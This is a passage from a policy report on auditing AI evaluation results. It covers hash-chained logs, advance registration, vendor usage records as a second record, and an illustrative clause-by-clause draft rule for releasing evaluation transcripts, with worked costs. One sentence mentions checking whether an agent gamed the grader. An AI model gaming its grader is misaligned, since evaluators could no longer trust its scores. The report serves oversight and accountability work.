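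The registry would not reveal unregistered tests, so a developer could run the tasks privately and register only when it expected a good score. It could also register several similar tests under different names and blame software faults for those it dropped. Registration suits a final test better than everyday development, when staff may run the same tasks hundreds of times to find bugs. A rule would have to allow those runs without an entry for each, and a developer could use them to practise for the final test.

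### Tamper-evident logs

The hashes described earlier let a reader detect changes to a published file. A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a growing record. Each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The evaluator could hide the change by recalculating the hashes stored in all later entries, so another party needs to hold a recent hash from the log, known as a checkpoint.

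A hash chain protects what the evaluator recorded, but it can't reveal a run that was never recorded. Zhao describes a recent experiment on the software that runs AI agents and keeps their logs, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Zhao proves that no amount of signing can fix this. The university group could have run 1,000 runs and logged them all, or run 1,060 and never logged 60 of them. The log, signatures and hashes would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both. Since "the group published every run" would be false in the second case, the only safe verdict is that the claim can't be settled from the records, which Zhao calls undecidable.

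### A second record kept by someone else

Auditors of company accounts check both that recorded transactions took place and that the company recorded every transaction. For the latter, they start from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. Zhao adapts this to claims about deployed AI agents and sets three conditions for supporting a claim. They carry over to evaluations fairly well:

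- **Coverage.** A record that the evaluator does not write must be able to show any run the evaluator left out.
- **Authorisation.** If a rule requires a person's approval, the record must show what exactly the person approved. A note that "a supervisor approved the reruns" is not enough. The approval should name the 60 crashed runs and come before the repeats, in a record that the evaluator does not control. One approval can cover all 60.
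- **Completeness, checked separately from integrity.** Proof that nobody altered the log is not proof that the log is complete.

The university group reaches each model through a vendor that counts its calls, so the vendor's usage record could serve as a second record. If the group tells the vendor which account it will use for a registered test, an auditor can compare the usage record with the published logs. The auditor would look for calls with no transcript, which would suggest missing runs, and transcripts with no calls, which would suggest invented ones.

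For the comparison to work, the group has to run the test on a separate account. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log shows three emails and the company's mail system shows four. A person might also have used the account that sent the fourth, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it. Similarly, extra calls on a shared university account might come from the test or from a student's homework. Even a separate account would not reveal runs the group made through another account or another vendor.

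One missing run disproves the claim that the group published everything, if the vendor's record clearly ties the run to the test. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the auditor has to rule out every way a run could have gone unrecorded. Zhao's proofs assume that the second party's records are accurate and that the audited party never invents an action. The second assumption is too generous for evaluators. They could write a false transcript, which is a good reason to compare the records in both directions. Zhao has also not tested the method on real audits.

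The three methods catch different problems:

| Method | Altered logs | Missing runs | Invented runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | No | Yes, if the entry gives the number of runs | No | Tests that nobody registered |
| Tamper-evident log with an outside checkpoint | Yes, after the checkpoint | No | No | Anything the evaluator never recorded |
| Second record | Only if it includes the content | Yes, on the routes it covers | Yes | Runs made by another route |

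A large frontier developer is harder to check because it runs its own models on its own servers. A log kept by another department would protect against a careless evaluation team, but not against a company decision to withhold data. If the developer instead rents computers from a cloud company, the bills show how many machine-hours it used, but not whether it used them for testing, training or serving customers.

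An outside evaluator could run the final test instead and keep its own logs, so that the developer is not the only one with a record. The developer could still practise on similar tasks beforehand. A cheaper option is to route the registered test through a small server that an auditor controls, which would record the time and hash of each call without storing any attack details. The auditor would then need the developer's cooperation to confirm that the model behind the server was the released one.

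## Wording a disclosure rule clause by clause

Reviewers and courts can enforce only what a rule's text requires. The phrase "high-level summary" in AB 2013 let companies answer in general terms, and loose wording in any of about a dozen places in a rule on evaluation data could have the same effect.

### How much the text should specify

Supporters of disclosure disagree about how detailed a law should be. John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

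*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers develop clear standards for the information companies publish, and that there be ways to verify safety claims independently. It also warns that early design choices can shape policy for a long time, which is a reason to draft the first laws carefully.

SB 53 is California's attempt at this "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check the claims. The report leaves open which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. It also says California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. Scott Singer was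 a lead writer of both reports, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent groups would.

Others doubt that officials can do the checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. It concludes that the frameworks may be better for managing a company's own risks than for holding it to account.

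California may soon tighten its rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

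A House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state duty to publish evaluation logs would probably count as such an obligation. But the bill would not change state procurement rules, so a state could still demand logs from companies that want to sell it AI systems. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than federal law does.

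Kirgis and colleagues rely less on law. They want community norms that penalize evaluators for skipping log analysis, and shared software that makes the analysis cheaper. They would make release the default expectation, with gated access where necessary.

Industry has mostly objected to disclosure laws in general, not to log release in particular. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Industry would presumably resist a law requiring transcripts more than one requiring summaries, objecting that review costs too much and that logs help attackers and show rivals how a company works.

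### Two wordings for each clause

The right-hand column of this table is a complete draft rule, invented for illustration. "Party" means whoever must release the files, and "regulator" includes a research funder.

| Clause | Loose wording | Illustrative draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of powerful AI models | (a) Anyone who runs or pays for an evaluation with public research money. (b) Large frontier developers, for evaluations they run or pay for. (c) Anyone else who uses an evaluation result to promote an AI product. Group (c) must publish only the results table and settings, and must keep its logs for the regulator. The regulator reviews the thresholds every two years. |
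| Trigger | When the evaluation is complete | The party states a result in public, or releases a model that it tested in a registered evaluation. If it only gives the result to officials, the files go to the archive sealed. |
| Files | Data necessary to validate the findings | The outcome of every run attempted, including crashed and repeated runs; the transcripts; the grader, its instructions and its decisions; the tasks and environment files; the scaffold; and the settings. Also anything else a competent outsider needs to recalculate a published figure or confirm a grade. The party must record all this during the test. |
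| Format | A machine-readable format | The original logs in a documented format that free software can open, and a results table with fields that the regulator names. The party must explain any empty field. |
| Withholding | The party may withhold confidential or sensitive information | The party may withhold personal information, trade secrets, other people's copyright material, specific help with causing serious harm, and tasks still in use. It must mark each gap and give the ground and an end date. Approved researchers may read withheld files unless a licence or consent form forbids it. No one may withhold pass or fail results, the number of runs, the dates or the name of whoever paid. |
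| Deadlines | In a timely manner | Results table, settings and hashes on the trigger date, or 14 days later if the evaluation was unregistered. Within 90 days, all files for a random fifth of the tasks that the party withholds only because they are in use. The rest when the party retires each task, and within 24 months at the latest. |
| Place of deposit | Publicly available | An archive independent of the party, with a named successor. The archive draws the random fifth and decides access requests within 30 days. No contract may forbid a deposit that the rule requires. |
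| Retention | For an appropriate period | Ten years from the trigger, restarting if a binding government decision relies on the result. Five years from the last run if nothing triggers release. Recordings of people follow their consent forms. |
| Funding | Reasonable costs are allowable | The funder pays a separate sum, even if the award ends early. Large frontier developers pay the archive in advance. Group (c) deposits for free. |
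| Checking | The party certifies that it has complied | Groups (a) and (b) register each final test before the first run. An unregistered result must carry that label. For registered tests, the regulator assigns and pays a reviewer, who regrades at least 100 runs of the reviewer's choice and compares the logs with a record that the party does not control. |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | After notice and 30 days to correct the fault, a large frontier developer pays 0.01% of annual revenue for each day of delay. Grantees lose their final payment. Others pay up to $500 a day. The regulator publishes a list of overdue files. |

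### Coverage and trigger

Under the loose coverage clause, a company can deny that its model is powerful. A computing threshold prevents this, but the number of models above it changes over time. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Legislators who meant to cover a few companies could end up covering many. The revenue test limits this, but it excludes a small company with a dangerous model.

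Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to update the figures and, if necessary, replace the metric. The draft's review every two years can update the figures but not replace the metric, so legislators would have to act if computing power stopped being a good guide to risk.

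Group (c) avoids the problem because it is defined by what a company does with a score, not by the company's size. Many small firms would have to learn the rule as a result, so the draft requires little of them.

If release depends on an evaluation being "complete", a company can call its results preliminary indefinitely. Even a defined trigger can leave doubt. SB 53 defines deployment, yet Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* tells companies' lawyers to identify every use that might count as deployment. It also notes that the law doesn't define "discover", although deadlines for reporting incidents run from discovery. The draft uses events that outsiders can usually date, such as a public statement or a model's release. However, a company would have to check its announcements before making them, and might announce less.

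### Naming files or stating a test

A general test such as "necessary to validate" can cover kinds of files that didn't exist when legislators wrote it. But a party that wants to keep its transcripts can argue that they aren't necessary, because what is necessary depends on what someone is trying to validate. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reader looking for capable actions may need only the record of what the agent did, while a reader deciding whether the agent gamed the grader also needs the full instructions and constraints. A party could interpret validation narrowly, for example as recounting passes, and release only the files needed for that.

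The US grant rule's version of the test also depends on what the field "commonly accepts", so it may become stronger over time. If more leaderboards publish their logs, it will become harder to argue that evaluators don't regard transcripts as necessary. The test could equally weaken if large companies stopped releasing transcripts.

A list of named files is easier to enforce, because a clerk can see whether a file is there. But lists go out of date. A list written for question-and-answer tests might name the question, the reply, the answer key and the score, but omit the tool calls and the database needed for the airline test. A list can also fail when the boundaries between files change. Kirgis and colleagues note that some benchmarks now include their own scaffold and that some vendors build tool use into their own interfaces. A party told to release "the scaffold" could then truthfully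 reply that part of it runs on the vendor's servers.

The draft's list sets a minimum, and the sentence after it covers anything else an outsider needs to recalculate a published figure or confirm a grade. Those two tasks should still make sense after file types change, and neither depends on the field's customs. This burdens the party, which must decide before the test what to record. The party also needs an allowance for anything the vendor refuses to supply, such as a model's full reasoning, and the requirement to explain any empty field provides one.

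A precise disclosure requirement can be very short. The Assembly committee's amendments to SB 53 required developers to include capability thresholds in their transparency reports and to disclose when a model exceeded one. It is easier to check whether a report contains that information than to settle whether a summary is adequate.

### Format, withholding and deadlines

As in Illinois, a company could claim to meet the loose format clause with one sentence in a data file. Naming a single file format would prevent this but might write a poor choice into law. The draft instead requires a documented format that free software can open, and standardises only the results table.

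A rule that exempts "confidential or sensitive" material would let a party withhold nearly everything without telling readers that anything was missing. The law firm ZwillGen already warns companies that excessive redactions under SB 53 could undercut their disclosures. Marking and justifying each gap takes staff time, though a passage that recurs in every transcript needs only one justification. The EU drug regulator's experience suggests that many confidentiality claims fail when someone asks for reasons.

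The draft partly answers the objection about attackers, because dangerous passages go only to approved readers and general attack methods may stay restricted permanently. It answers the objection about rivals less well, because an approved reader with ties to a competitor could learn how a developer's scaffold works, and a contract can't undo that. The archive should therefore ask applicants about their employers and funders, and may have to turn some away. Anyone who thinks even gated release is too risky could still accept the rest of the draft, since the results table reveals no questions or methods.

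A rule that requires release "in a timely manner" would let a group wait until vendors had retired every model it tested. Fixed deadlines are harder on small groups, where one student may be doing all the work. The regulator could grant a single extension if the results table is already public.

### Deposit, retention and funding

Under the loose deposit clause, a party can post the files on its own website, change them later, or take the page down. Requiring deposit in an independent archive prevents this, but a suitable archive has to exist, and someone has to pay staff who can judge requests for dangerous material.

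A retention requirement can be dropped before a bill becomes law. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which scored SB 53 while it was still a bill, listed a requirement to retain audit reports for five years. The final law doesn't require audits, so there are no such reports to keep. "An appropriate period" is weaker than a fixed term, since a company could decide that a month was appropriate. Storing records for the draft's ten years costs little, but the twelve testers may have agreed to a shorter period for their recordings, so their consent forms take priority.

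Calling costs "allowable" permits a grantee to spend money it may not have. A separate sum from the funder would fix this. The regulator needs money as well. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, about ten times its current budget. The agency would then run both a transparency regime and a system of independent audits.

### Checking and penalties

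A party that certifies its own compliance will probably report that it has complied. Outside checks need qualified people, and it is uncertain whether there will be enough of them. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that Illinois is the only US state to require audits of AI developers' safety practices. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two new California laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verification organisations, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

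The draft lets the reviewer choose which runs to regrade, because a targeted check can find grading errors that a random sample would probably miss. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly failed 12 of one model's attack runs. A random sample of 100 of the 3,000 runs would have only about a one in three chance of including any of those 12, while the targeted check of 15 failed attack runs would almost certainly include at least one.

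A daily penalty, unlike a flat one, gives a late company a reason to hurry. At 0.01% of revenue a day, a company with revenue of $20 billion would owe $2 million for each day after the 30-day notice period. A company would probably contest penalties of this size in court, so the regulator would need a clear record of what was missing and when.

### The draft applied to the 200 tasks

Suppose the university group and the large frontier developer both registered the test in advance. The university group publishes its results for all three models. The developer reports results for two models in their system cards and keeps the third for its own staff, giving officials a summary.

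For 177 of the 200 tasks, the only problem is that both parties still use them. These are the 165 ordinary tasks and the 12 attack tasks whose flaws are old and have been fixed. A fifth of 177, rounded up, is 36.

| Material | University group | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public on the trigger date | 3,000 results, settings and hashes | 2,000 results, settings and hashes |
| Public within 90 days | 540 transcripts and 36 GB of environment files | 360 transcripts and 36 GB of environment files |
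| Gated now, public within 24 months | 2,340 transcripts, 225 of them without licensed passages, and 141 GB of environment files | 1,560 transcripts, 150 of them without licensed passages, and 141 GB of environment files |
| Gated until the danger passes | 120 transcripts and 8 GB of environment files | 80 transcripts and 8 GB of environment files |
| Kept, with no outside readers | Licensed text, including 15 GB of environment files | The same licensed text |
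| Sealed for officials and the reviewer | Nothing | 1,000 results and transcripts for the third model |

The testers' totals for each task are also public. Their recordings are gated if the consent forms allow it. Otherwise, the parties keep the recordings but don't release them.

This example shows a flaw in the draft. Both parties use the same 200 tasks, so if the archive drew a separate random fifth for each party, about 65 tasks would become public instead of 36. The rule should require one draw per test, however many parties use it.

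The costs below use the earlier assumptions of $60 an hour, five minutes to check a transcript and a language model to flag suspicious ones. The deposit line uses Dryad's fee as a guide.

| Work | University group | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 200 tasks | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Screening transcripts before release | $4,600 | $3,400 |
| Deposit | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Ten years of the party's own storage | $600 | $600 |
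| Ten access requests over the first two years | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Regrading 100 runs at 15 minutes each | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total | $15,450 | $14,250 |

Lawyers' time would be extra, and it might cost the developer more than everything else. Even without lawyers, the university group's cost of $15,450 is nearly three times the $5,500 it would cost to run the test. This supports the critics who say release is expensive, and is why the draft makes the funder pay.

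Handling access requests is the largest expense, so gating costs more than open release. If the parties published the 177 unproblematic tasks at once, most requests would be unnecessary, but later models might have been trained on the questions. Immediate publication would be better for a test that evaluators plan to replace within a few months. Gating would cost less if few people applied, but then few outsiders would have read the transcripts.

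### A small developer

Suppose a firm of ten people builds a booking agent on another company's model. The firm runs the 200 tasks five times each and advertises a success rate of 61%. It has not trained a model, so SB 53 does not apply to it.

Under the draft, the firm belongs to group (c). It would publish a table of 1,000 rows, of which 610 should be passes, and label the result unregistered. It would also keep about 2 GB of transcripts for ten years, at a total cost of less than $10. Outsiders could check the arithmetic and the number of runs attempted, but would need the regulator's help to find grading errors or runs the firm left out.

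The firm would spend the most on working out what the rule requires. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argues that inconsistent state requirements are especially hard on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The firm's expense would multiply if three states each required different fields in the results table. A shared list of fields would help a firm this size more than any exemption from the smaller duties.

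The draft does not cover some small developers with very capable models. Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue trains such a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and never mentions the results. It is below the revenue threshold and does not use the results for promotion, so it would not have to release anything. Removing the revenue threshold for tests of dangerous abilities would close this gap, but the company would then pay roughly what the large developer pays.

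### An outside body that the developer pays

Suppose the large frontier developer hires a testing company to run the 200 tasks and quotes one figure from the company's report. If a rule covered only "evaluation data that the developer holds", the developer could release the report and truthfully say that it had no logs. The testing company could then say that its contract forbids it to release them.

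The draft makes the developer responsible for disclosure because the developer paid for the test, and it overrides the contract with the testing company. The testing company would send the logs directly to the archive, which would also keep the developer from editing them. If the developer commissioned three tests and quoted only the best, releasing the model would make the other two results public as well, provided all three were registered. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to find the unregistered tests through payment or usage records.

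The testing company sells its private questions, and the draft would make them public after 24 months. The company might respond by raising its prices, writing new tasks more often, or turning the work down, and a rule that drove outside testers away would defeat its purpose. A drafter could give testing companies a longer period if an independent reviewer first reads the tasks and reports any faults.

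The tester also needs protection if the developer sues it for depositing the logs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which legally protect third-party evaluators who follow set rules. The draft's ban on contracts that forbid a deposit provides part of this protection, but it doesn't protect a tester who publishes criticism.

### A result that appears only in a company post

If the developer's chief executive wrote on social media that an unreleased model passes 53% of the 200 tasks, and the company published nothing else, neither the US grant rule nor SB 53 would require the company to publish the results behind the post.

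Under the draft, the post is a public statement of a result. If the company hadn't registered the test, it would have 14 days to publish the results table, labelled as unregistered. Deleting the post would not remove the duty. The draft needs to define "states a result". A workable definition would cover any number, ranking or comparison that the company or one of its officers attributes to a test, and would exclude leaks and employees' personal remarks.

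A company could avoid the rule by writing "our best booking agent yet", which names no test. Readers would then not see the 53% pass rate, though an unsupported boast is easier to discount than a precise figure without evidence. The company might also argue in court that the duty punishes it for speaking, and the outcome of xAI's appeal could affect the strength of that argument. The state could answer that US advertising law already requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products before they make them. A company that advertises a 53% pass rate should therefore already have the evidence, and the draft would require the company to publish it.
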